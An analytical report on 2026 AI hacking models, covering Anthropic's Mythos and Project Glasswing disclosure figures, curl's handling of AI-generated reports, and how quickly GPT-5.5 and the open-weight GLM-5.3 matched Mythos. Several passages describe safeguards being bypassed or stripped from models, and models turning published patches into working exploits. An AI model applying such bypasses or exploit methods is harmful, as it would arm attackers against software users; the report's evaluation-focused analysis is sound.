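Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 November. Fable 5.2 blocks about 60% fewer security requests than its predecessor, although Anthropic says its protection is just as strong. An older Opus model answers the requests it blocks. In a test of 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, while Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off. But Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) points to a footnote in which Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are roughly equal on its other hacking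 tests. The new models' standard price is $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

### Founding thesis or marketing

What Anthropic did once it had Mythos Preview fits the build-first argument well. The company recognised the danger and told Platformer that, before the public launch, it had briefed senior American officials, including the agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. It then gave defenders a tool that attackers did not have. Alex Stamos, who expected open-weight models to catch up within about six months, called the project "a big deal, and really necessary".

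Anthropic also withheld the model when its own rules did not require it to. It noted in the system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. Anthropic voluntarily gave up nine weeks of general sales, which is better evidence of good intentions than a warning alone.

People who call this marketing may mean that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. They can point to curl, to AISLE's small models, and to the thousands of flaws that outsiders could not examine in April. GPT-5.5 also equalled Mythos Preview on a range of tests, and its release did not cause a catastrophe. Epoch AI replies that some of those comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview, while others used tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. The results from the AI Security Institute and ExploitBench make it very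 hard to argue that the exploit-writing ability was made up. The charge of exaggeration is more reasonable about finding flaws, where the advance over older models is still uncertain.

They may also mean that Anthropic used a real danger to sell its products, and there is better evidence for this. The launch partners include some of the world's largest buyers of software, and a free trial is an ordinary way to win such customers. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for its own service, which presumably cost it less than that to provide, and donated $4 million in cash. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), by June the leading AI companies were converging on selective access as a way to control their best hacking models while still making money from them.

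AppSec Santa (2026) quotes a TechCrunch headline from the end of April, which reported that OpenAI had criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos and then restricted its own hacking model. This suggests that OpenAI came to see a real risk, and it is sometimes offered as proof that Anthropic's restriction was sensible. But OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to copy the restriction, given the publicity around Mythos Preview.

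## Project Glasswing: flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May 2026, about six weeks after Project Glasswing began, its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in their own software that were rated high or critical, the top two of four severity levels. In its update that day, Anthropic wrote that software security had once been limited by how quickly people could find flaws, and was now limited by how quickly they could check, report and fix them.

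Anthropic had also been scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anyone can read and reuse such software, and volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic publishes running totals for this work, so outsiders can follow it fairly closely, but they know much less about what the partners did with their own products.

### From candidate to installed fix

One of the open-source flaws was in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to make secure connections. Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so that a fake bank site would look genuine. Like every other finding, this flaw began as a candidate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produces, before anyone checks it. Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidates from Mythos Preview and other Claude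 models on its disclosure dashboard by 2 November.

Anthropic sends some candidates to one of six outside security firms. The firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and how serious it is, and writes a report for the maintainers. By 2 November the firms had checked 6,376 candidates, about 17% of the total, and judged 6,009 of them to be real. Anthropic can run more copies of a model whenever it likes, but each check takes hours of a skilled person's time, and the company says this step limits the pace.

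Only 1,862 of the checked findings had reached maintainers. A firm had confirmed up to 4,147 others that nobody had reported, although some were duplicates or already known. Anthropic blames limited capacity, and maintainers are short of capacity too. In May, several told the company they were severely stretched, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. In total, 680 projects had received 5,087 reports.

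In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average presumably excludes flaws still waiting for a patch. Maintainers usually have to fit repairs around other work.

The queue appears to have grown. By May, maintainers had responded to 1,451 of 1,596 reports (91%), according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). By November, they had responded to 3,635 of 5,087 (71%). Some of the later reports were probably too recent for a reply.

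Anthropic delays publishing flaws so that users have time to update. It follows the industry custom of publishing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes first. Maintainers decide whether to issue a notice, and some fix the flaw without one. A notice may be a CVE or an advisory on GitHub, where many projects keep their code.

The wolfSSL maintainers had released their patch by late May, but manufacturers still had to build it into their devices' software before any owner could install it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release the fix, and warns that this does not mean users have it. Its totals therefore do not measure how many people Project Glasswing has protected.

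### The share of flaws fixed

Anthropic publishes a dashboard with totals for each stage and a ledger of individual findings, each with a digital fingerprint and a status such as "disclosed" or "fixed". The two give different figures for how many flaws maintainers have fixed, and the project's critics have tended to quote one figure and its defenders the other.

The table gives both. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, recorded the dashboard's first total of 97 fixes. The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Patrick Garrity is a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws.

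| Date in 2026 | Out of | Fixed, Anthropic's totals | Fixed, ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 530 serious flaws reported to maintainers | 75 (14.2%) | – |
| 22 May | 23,019 candidates of any severity | 97 (0.4%) | 27 (0.1%) |
| 8 September | 26,153 candidates of any severity | 421 (1.6%) | 202 (0.8%) |
| 2 November | 37,966 candidates of any severity | 629 (1.7%) | 217 (0.6%) |
| 2 November | 6,009 findings confirmed by outside firms | 629 (10.5%) | 217 (3.6%) |
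| 2 November | 5,087 findings reported to maintainers | 629 (12.4%) | 217 (4.3%) |

The share of all candidates that were fixed is a poor measure of repair, because nobody could have fixed most of them. More than 28,000 had neither been checked by an outside firm nor sent to a maintainer. The share of confirmed findings that were fixed is a fairer measure, but the figure of 10.5% is too high because the 629 fixes include some for flaws that no firm had checked. The share of reported findings that were fixed is the best guide to how maintainers are coping. It doubled from 6.1% in May to 12.4% in November, but seven out of eight reports still had no fix.

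Maintainers fixed 532 flaws between 22 May and 2 November, or about 100 a month. At that rate, they would need almost four years to fix the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, even if Anthropic sent no more. The real backlog is smaller, because maintainers will decide that many reports need no security fix. Even so, the simple model's r, the share of found flaws that maintainers fix in time, looks closer to 0.1 than to the 0.5 in the worked example.

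### VulnCheck's criticism

On 9 November, Garrity published the harshest assessment of the project so far, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026). He had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published that year, and knew of only two that attackers had used. By his count, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings since September, while maintainers had fixed just 15 more. Over the same period, ledger entries marked as duplicates had risen from 2 to more than 1,600. He called the result "a staggering failure" and argued that Anthropic was passing the work of checking findings to the volunteers it had promised to help.

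VulnCheck has a commercial interest, as *Glasswing* (2026) from the German AI site KIberblick points out, and the article ends with an advertisement for its products. KIberblick checked Garrity's numbers against the dashboard and found them accurate, but disagreed with some of his interpretations.

The figure of 15 new fixes is the most misleading, because it comes from the ledger, while Anthropic's own total rose by 208 over the same two months. The ledger had been behind from the start. In June, VulnCheck noted that the ledger's count had stayed at 27 fixed flaws for nearly three weeks while Anthropic was claiming 88 published advisories. Garrity's list of 442 CVEs is twice as long as the ledger's list of fixes, which also suggests that the ledger is incomplete.

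Anthropic deliberately waits until about 45 days after a patch to reveal a finding, which explains part of the delay but not all of it. The 421 fixes that Anthropic had counted by 8 September were all at least 55 days old on 2 November, yet the ledger still listed only 217. Garrity suspects that nobody is reviewing the ledger properly. Anthropic could settle much of the argument by reconciling the two records.

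Garrity also misread the duplicates as proof of his earlier warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic sat on them. Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. Duplicates made up 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries, or 23%. If the unchecked candidates contain a similar share, the headline figure of 37,966 overstates the number of separate flaws by thousands.

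Other evidence supports his warning better. In September, he found that 18 of the flaws listed in the ledger had been patched before Anthropic reported them. Other people may have found some of these flaws independently, and ordinary repairs may have removed others by chance. Either way, the outside firms had spent time on problems that no longer existed.

The small number of exploited flaws is hard to interpret. Garrity thinks it shows that the danger was exaggerated. But the project aimed to fix flaws before attackers could use them, so success would also produce a low number. Attackers may also have used flaws without anyone noticing. A useful test would compare the 442 with equally serious flaws that other people found, but two exploited flaws are too few for much of a comparison.

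His point about severity is stronger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The outside firms agreed with Claude far more often, giving exactly the same rating in 88% of cases. Anthropic says that maintainers apply project-specific rules, which Claude does not have when it rates a flaw. This explanation is reasonable, but maintainers also know how others use their software. If their ratings are right, about half of the flaws that Anthropic calls serious are not serious.

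Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the 2017 study of rediscovery, had complained about the lack of evidence months earlier in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Outsiders can now examine some of the findings, because Anthropic has since published details of those whose disclosure period has ended, including critical flaws in widely used programs such as OpenSSL and the chat software Rocket.Chat.

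### Repairs by companies that own their code

These totals exclude flaws the partners fixed in their own products. A company that uses Mythos Preview to find a flaw in its own software can patch it without announcing it, and does not have to credit Anthropic if it publishes a CVE.

Firefox is the best-documented case. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 that it found while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. According to etn.se's *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl*, 180 of the 271 were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Across all versions of the browser, Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in April, compared with a record of 31 the year before.

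Mythos Preview was probably not responsible for the whole increase. If the 271 are part of April's total, Mozilla fixed another 152 flaws that month, which is still almost five times the old record.

Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. These figures come from Anthropic, which did not say how many of the bugs Cloudflare had fixed.

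Other partners were releasing more patches. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many as usual into one release, and Microsoft expected its updates to "continue trending larger for some time". Both are consistent with the project's AI finding more flaws, but other AI tools, human researchers and a larger security staff could also have contributed.

In the first three weeks of Claude Security, the product that scans customers' own code, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 of Anthropic's findings by the same date. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to the fact that a business can repair its own code at once, while an open-source fix usually needs a volunteer and a confidential exchange of reports.

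Those 2,100 repairs also weaken one argument for building dangerous capabilities first, because customers made them with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. Anthropic says such models miss the most sophisticated flaws, but many organisations evidently had thousands of simpler ones that they could start fixing without a restricted model.

### What the reports did to curl

In May, Mythos Preview scanned curl, the file-transfer tool, and found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Three of these described limitations that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the fourth was an ordinary bug, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026). The scan also reported about 20 other bugs, nearly all of them real.

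Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing, although AI tools curl had used earlier had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes.

By then the maintainers were receiving AI-assisted reports from many people besides Anthropic. Stenberg (2026) announced that curl would accept no security reports from 1 July to 3 August, to give its maintainers a holiday. Anyone who found a flaw in those five weeks had to wait to report it, but an attacker who found it could exploit it immediately.

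Maintainers had long complained about "slop", meaning AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (October 2026) that such reports had practically disappeared since the spring. Curl had received hundreds of reports in the preceding few months, all made with some help from AI, and they were typically accurate. He considers these reports a much harder problem than slop, because maintainers can reject nonsense quickly but have to investigate a plausible report.

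Dismissing minor flaws would not help much either. If a project refuses to issue a CVE for a real flaw, the finder can appeal and somebody else will issue it. Each CVE makes work for everyone who uses the software, even if the flaw would almost never occur in practice. Stenberg describes models that try strange combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens, then report the result as a security problem.

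On 26 October, curl began posting reports of low- and medium-severity flaws on a public page, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Such reports had made up over 90% of submissions in recent years. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, said that all the key maintainers felt overloaded. He accepted that attackers would get slightly longer to exploit the flaws, and saw no way to avoid it. A drawback of finding flaws faster than people can repair them is that the project now publishes some of them before it has a patch.

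At the end of October, curl joined a new Anthropic service called OSS Scanner, which scans open-source projects free of charge. On 5 November it received an email listing 45 flaws, one of medium severity and 44 low, as well as 23 ordinary bugs. VulnCheck's article four days later cited an interim count in which curl had published 34 of the reports, rejected 19 as vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. The team then finished its initial assessment, which Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published on 18 November:

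| Curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security flaw of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong report had the problem backwards, and the repair it recommended would have created the very flaw it warned about.

Only 11% of the reports described a security flaw by curl's standards, which the project had recently raised, but 91% identified something worth fixing. This largely reconciles curl's experience with the 94.2% of checked findings that Anthropic counts as valid. The outside firms count any real problem, including known ones and ones that the maintainers will never fix, whereas curl counts a problem as a security flaw only if it could hurt its users. Both percentages can be right, but curl's 11% is the better guide to how much safer a project becomes.

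Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but too long, and that bugs were labelled vulnerabilities much too readily. The suggested patches were sometimes almost exactly what curl needed, but more often someone had to work through the report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open on 18 November. Stenberg said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained this trivial.

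### Anthropic's response to the bottleneck

OSS Scanner is Anthropic's main answer to the shortage of people who can check findings. When it launched the service on 8 October, the company had more than 29,000 candidates and had manually reviewed about 6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted them in bulk. (The figure of 3,225 for November is lower because Anthropic stopped counting duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn.)

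The scanner sends its reports straight to the maintainers without human review. In a test described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), professional security testers examined 97 serious findings that an early version had made in 48 projects. They judged 85 good enough to report under Anthropic's normal disclosure rules. Another 11 were real but duplicated known problems or other findings, and one was invalid.

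This looks far better than curl's result, but the test covered only findings rated high or critical, and curl received none of those. The outside firms remove false alarms and also deal with the most serious findings first, so a low-severity problem may never reach a maintainer. A project that joins the scanner loses both the accuracy check and this prioritisation, and the prioritisation would have mattered more for curl.

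Anthropic has tried to limit the burden. Projects have to apply, and the company says the service is for teams that already keep up with serious reports and have time for more. Projects can pause the reports, leave, or tell the scanner how to rate severity. The usual 90-day deadline does not apply unless Anthropic later confirms a finding. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that Anthropic's reports, including the unreviewed ones, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. A report with a working exploit was especially useful, because an engineer could verify it right away.

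The projects that most need help may be unable to use the scanner, because a lone volunteer with a backlog does not meet its conditions. In May, Anthropic also began supporting Alpha-Omega, a programme that helps maintainers sort and process reports. That addresses the shortage more directly, as does paying people to write fixes.

Careful checking seems to help too, at least on a small scale. KIberblick's founder runs a service that also uses AI to find flaws in open-source software. He says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported to 15 projects, and he credits the checking each finding gets before it is reported. Anthropic has sent an average of 7.5 reports per project, compared with his 8, so volume alone may not explain why maintainers have fixed so few of Anthropic's. But the founder is promoting his own service, and he may have chosen projects that respond quickly.

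Another approach is to make flaws unreachable, so that nobody has to find them one at a time. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic searched 25 large projects for code that was unnecessarily exposed to outsiders. In OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, a stranger could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code for a feature that was switched off by default. The maintainers changed this in version 10.6, putting about 20% of the code out of reach of anyone who had not logged in. Anthropic plans to add the method to OSS Scanner. Such a change protects users against every flaw in the unreachable code, including undiscovered ones, and the maintainers have to review it only once.

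## How long the head start lasted: GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.3

Project Glasswing gave defenders a tool that attackers lacked, but by November maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. How much the unfixed flaws matter depends on when attackers could use a comparable model. Two rivals caught up in 2026. In April, the month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as that model on British government tests. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai launched the open-weight model GLM-5.3.

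### GPT-5.5 catches up in April

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GPT-5.5 the same kinds of test as Mythos Preview. On expert-level puzzles, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. This difference is within the margin of error. AISI had earlier put Mythos Preview at 73%, so that model's two scores differ by more than the 2.8 points between the models. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, had scored 52.4%. GPT-5.5 also captured the whole simulated company network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview.

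GPT-5.5 was very close behind the model that Anthropic's partners were using, but probably did not match it. The partners had the later, stronger version of Mythos Preview. It sometimes completed the Cooling Tower simulation, which GPT-5.5 could not complete. Epoch AI's hacking index also puts Mythos Preview further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5 is.

This is good evidence for the inevitability premise. OpenAI could hardly have trained GPT-5.5 in response to an announcement made a few weeks earlier, so it would almost certainly have had a model with this ability whatever Anthropic did. AISI also regards the ability as a by-product of general improvements, which every large developer wants.

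It is less clear that GPT-5.5 ended the defenders' head start. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public through ChatGPT and its API, which lets customers' programs use the model, and relied on safeguards to block malicious requests. AISI's testers took six hours to find a way around the safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

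Some attackers may therefore have had help from GPT-5.5 in the spring. But OpenAI could still watch for suspicious use, close accounts and repair the safeguards, as it tried to do after AISI's test. Attackers who depended on GPT-5.5 could lose access to it at any time.

The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might not have needed to restrict Mythos Preview, or might have restricted it because the company was short of computing power. The first suggestion holds only if selling GPT-5.5 to everyone was safe, which AISI did not test.

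### GLM-5.3 and its weights

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. The weights were therefore due on about 28 August. Customers could use the model through Z.ai's own service in the meantime.

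Accounts differ on whether Z.ai wanted a model good at hacking. Axios writes that the company had specifically trained the model for security work. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai calls the ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected as the company expanded the later stages of training. Both could be true if Z.ai included some security tasks in training and they improved the model's hacking ability more than the company had planned.

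The model card also says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June. A base model is what the first and usually most expensive stage of training produces, so all of GLM-5.3's gains came from later stages. Z.ai's score on ExploitBench, which tests exploit-writing on flaws in the Chrome browser, rose from 24.4% to 54.4% between the two launches, which were 59 days apart, according to KrASIA. A developer that already has a good base model can evidently make its models much more dangerous within a couple of months, so the defenders' head start can end with little warning.

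Anthropic then ran its own test of GLM-5.3. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%). That difference could easily be chance. However, the figures count attempts, so a model that exploits a few flaws repeatedly can score the same as one that exploits many flaws once each.

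In a second test, which Anthropic designed, the models had to take full control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. Anthropic also had researchers look for unknown flaws with GLM-5.3's help. With less than an hour of one researcher's attention over a day, the model found several flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. Other researchers found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers. Anthropic reported the browser flaws to the maintainer.

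Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if governments become wary of open-weight models, so its results need outside support. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the American standards institute, reached broadly similar conclusions in September. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai was more modest, acknowledging that the model was better at finding and confirming flaws than at the deeper stages of exploitation, according to KrASIA.

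Z.ai had spent two weeks strengthening GLM-5.3's safeguards, but they could still be bypassed or removed. The model refused openly malicious requests in Anthropic's tests, but one simple method got it to cooperate 64% of the time and another 92%. A copy that Anthropic altered cooperated every time. The alteration cut refusals on two collections of harmful requests from over 90% to 3% and 2%, with little effect on the model's general scientific ability. Several developers published altered copies within days of the model's release, so an attacker did not need to know how to make one. Kumari adds that, according to Anthropic, the same methods did not have this effect on Claude models with their safeguards on.

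*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the strongest hacking models. A temporary restriction also gives defenders a short head start, but most of them can do little in two weeks.

### Counting the days

The length of Anthropic's lead depends on the start and end dates used. AISI dates GPT-5.5's results to April, so the table uses 30 April as the latest date for that model. It uses 28 August for GLM-5.3's weights.

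| Count from | To GPT-5.5 | To GLM-5.3 as a service | To GLM-5.3's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview | 65 days at most | 171 days | 185 days |
| 7 April, when Anthropic announced it | 23 days at most | 129 days | 143 days |
| 9 June, when Anthropic announced Fable 5 for general release | None | 66 days | 80 days |

The lead lasted six months or less than one month, depending on which dates are compared. Counting from February overstates Anthropic's lead, because it compares when Anthropic began using its model privately with when its rivals began selling theirs publicly. OpenAI and Z.ai must also have used their models privately for a while before selling them.

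For defence, the head start should be measured from when defenders got the model to when attackers could use a similar one without supervision. The first Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April, so they had a little over five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Most defenders had much less time. The roughly 150 organisations that joined in June, many of them in power, water and healthcare, had 87 days. Anthropic was extending Mythos 5 scans to business customers on 21 August, which gave them about a week. Independent researchers could apply for access from 6 October, 39 days after the weights came out.

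These defenders could start work without waiting for Anthropic by using GPT-5.5 or an older Claude model, and customers fixed thousands of flaws that way. But Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would need the most advanced tools, and only about 200 organisations had joined Glasswing by the summer. Nearly everyone else benefited from the head start only through the patches that those organisations and the open-source maintainers released.

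### Why estimates of the lag differ

Researchers have also tried to measure how far open-weight models usually trail closed ones, which would help a developer predict its next head start. Their estimates for hacking range from about four to seven months.

| Estimate | Date in 2026 | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research | April | Hacking tasks, by the time they take a person | 5.7 months |
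| AISI, separate skills | July | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | July | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | September | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the range comes from differences between the tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 tasks that each test a particular skill. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of 32 steps and then stalled, getting only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than tasks. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2's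 hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6.

The two estimates for GLM-5.3 are harder to reconcile. Kumari reports that CAISI found the model about four months behind the American frontier on a combination of hacking tests. Four months before the August launch was mid-April, just after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch AI's hacking index. If that gap is also counted back from the launch, it leads to January or February, when no outsider had heard of Mythos. So the two estimates imply different answers to whether GLM-5.3 was a Mythos-class model.

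When the frontier jumps suddenly, a tiny difference in scores can produce this kind of disagreement. Suppose the best closed model scored 100 in February, a new one scored 130 in April, and an open-weight model scores 128 in August. If the lag is measured from the closed model with the most similar score, the one from April, it is four months. If it is measured from the latest closed model whose score the open model has actually reached, the one from February, it is six. Mythos Preview was such a jump, so estimates of the lag behind it are unusually sensitive to the method.

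The choice of tests may matter here too, because Epoch AI's index mostly measures exploit-writing, which Z.ai says is GLM-5.3's weaker area. But ExploitBench also measures exploit-writing, and GLM-5.3 came within six successes of Mythos Preview on that test.

The lag in general ability is shorter. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, so the estimate also depends on whether it is for the best open model or a more typical one. Defenders should use the estimate for the best model, because attackers can choose which model to download.

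It is uncertain whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months in 2026. But according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag in general ability grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. CAISI put the lag at about four months for both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

Lyptus Research tested models on 291 hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found that the length of task a model could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models trailed closed ones by 5.7 months. At any given time, the best open models could therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

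The open models are also cheaper, which partly makes up for their weakness. A long attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with either of the Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude. In November, the testing company Vals found that an open DeepSeek model completed an average of 73% of the tasks in two simulated attacks, at $2 to $3 per attack, while OpenAI's best restricted hacking model completed 81%, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*.

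Whether the lead lasted four months or seven mattered less to Project Glasswing than the speed of repairs. Open-source maintainers were fixing about 100 of Anthropic's reported flaws a month, so three extra months would have allowed about 300 more repairs, when thousands of reports were waiting.

### The forecasts made in advance

In April, Alex Stamos guessed that open-weight models might catch up at finding bugs in about six months, around early October. GLM-5.3's weights came out in less than five months. He slightly overestimated how long defenders had, but it was a good forecast, especially because he limited it to finding bugs, the part of the work GLM-5.3 does best. On Epoch AI's stricter measure, GLM-5.3 had not caught up by August, so defenders may have had longer than six months.

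Anthropic forecast on 2 June that many other AI companies would have models with comparable hacking ability within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027). AISI had already found GPT-5.5 comparable on most of its tests, and GLM-5.3 followed less than three months after the forecast. The forecast may still prove accurate, because two companies are not "many". But it was a poor guide for defenders, who needed to know when the first comparable open-weight model would arrive. A power company that joined Glasswing in June and planned for at least six months of safety would have had less than three.

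AISI was more cautious, warning in July that GLM-5.2's lag did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large improvement seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A steady lag is an average over many small improvements, and nobody knew whether a large one would take longer to copy. By CAISI's measure, Z.ai copied the large improvement about as quickly as the smaller ones.

### Attacks on fixes that had not reached users

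Once an attacker has an open-weight model, even a flaw that maintainers have fixed can be dangerous until users install the fix. Anthropic had studied this with Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* (2026) reports that the model turned 8 of 18 Firefox security patches into working exploits. It built the first within an hour of the patch's publication, 18 days before Mozilla was due to ship the fixed version. It also built eight exploits from 21 patched flaws in Windows, whose source code is not public. These exploits cost about $2,000 each and gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Anthropic found that its publicly available models could also build some exploits with their safeguards off, but fewer.

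In the autumn, Epoch AI tried the same idea with GLM-5.3, a model that anyone could download. Aiden Ament, Yafah Edelman and four colleagues gave it a released version of Firefox and the changes Mozilla had since made public, then left it to work. According to Epoch AI, it produced working attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Visiting a malicious web page was enough for an attacker to steal files from the user's computer. The releases dated from 17 September to 26 October, and each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours, according to the Russian article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox*.

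Users could do nothing about this because Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet released them in an update. In the simple model, d (the share of systems with the fix installed) is zero during this part of the patch gap. Mozilla made six releases in under six weeks, so the next one was usually about a week away, while the AI model needed at most two days.

Every attack also needed one unpublished flaw, which GLM-5.3 found again in each of six separate attempts. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. Although people in the 2017 studies rarely found the same flaws as each other, this result supports the idea that a defender with a similar model could find many of an attacker's flaws first.

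Mozilla had worked with Mythos Preview since the spring and had fixed hundreds of flaws, but not this one. A later change to the browser may have introduced it, or Mozilla's searches may have missed it. If they missed it, even one of the best-prepared organisations in Project Glasswing had left open a flaw that an attacker could find for about $1,000.

The same method failed on Chrome, even after Epoch AI had spent about $100,000, roughly a hundred times the cost of an attack on one Firefox release. Good defences therefore still make a difference. But the failure doesn't prove that Chrome is safe, because a government or a successful criminal group could afford the same sum, and the Russian article warns that a better model might succeed.

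Anthropic, by contrast, had used the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash to build a working attack from two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and cost $20.40. The researcher had chosen the flaws and supplied public information about them, which made the model's task much easier than the one Epoch AI set.

Epoch AI wants software makers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and to avoid publishing fixes together for flaws that an attacker could combine. Attackers were soon using AI to exploit the patch gap. On 17 November, Google reported finding a server running software that studied published fixes and attacked websites that had not installed them, with no person approving the attacks. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* says this was the first such case Google had seen.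 The software could use several language models, including some on the operator's own computers, where no AI company could have monitored or stopped their use.

### Would an open Mythos in April have been a disaster?

If attackers had a comparable model by the end of August, the following months give some indication of what they might have done with Mythos Preview in April. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in early autumn that an accidental release of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have increased the number of attacks, but that the world would have been "more or less fine" (reprinted in Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold as Mythos Preview and its weights had been public for more than a month, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed.

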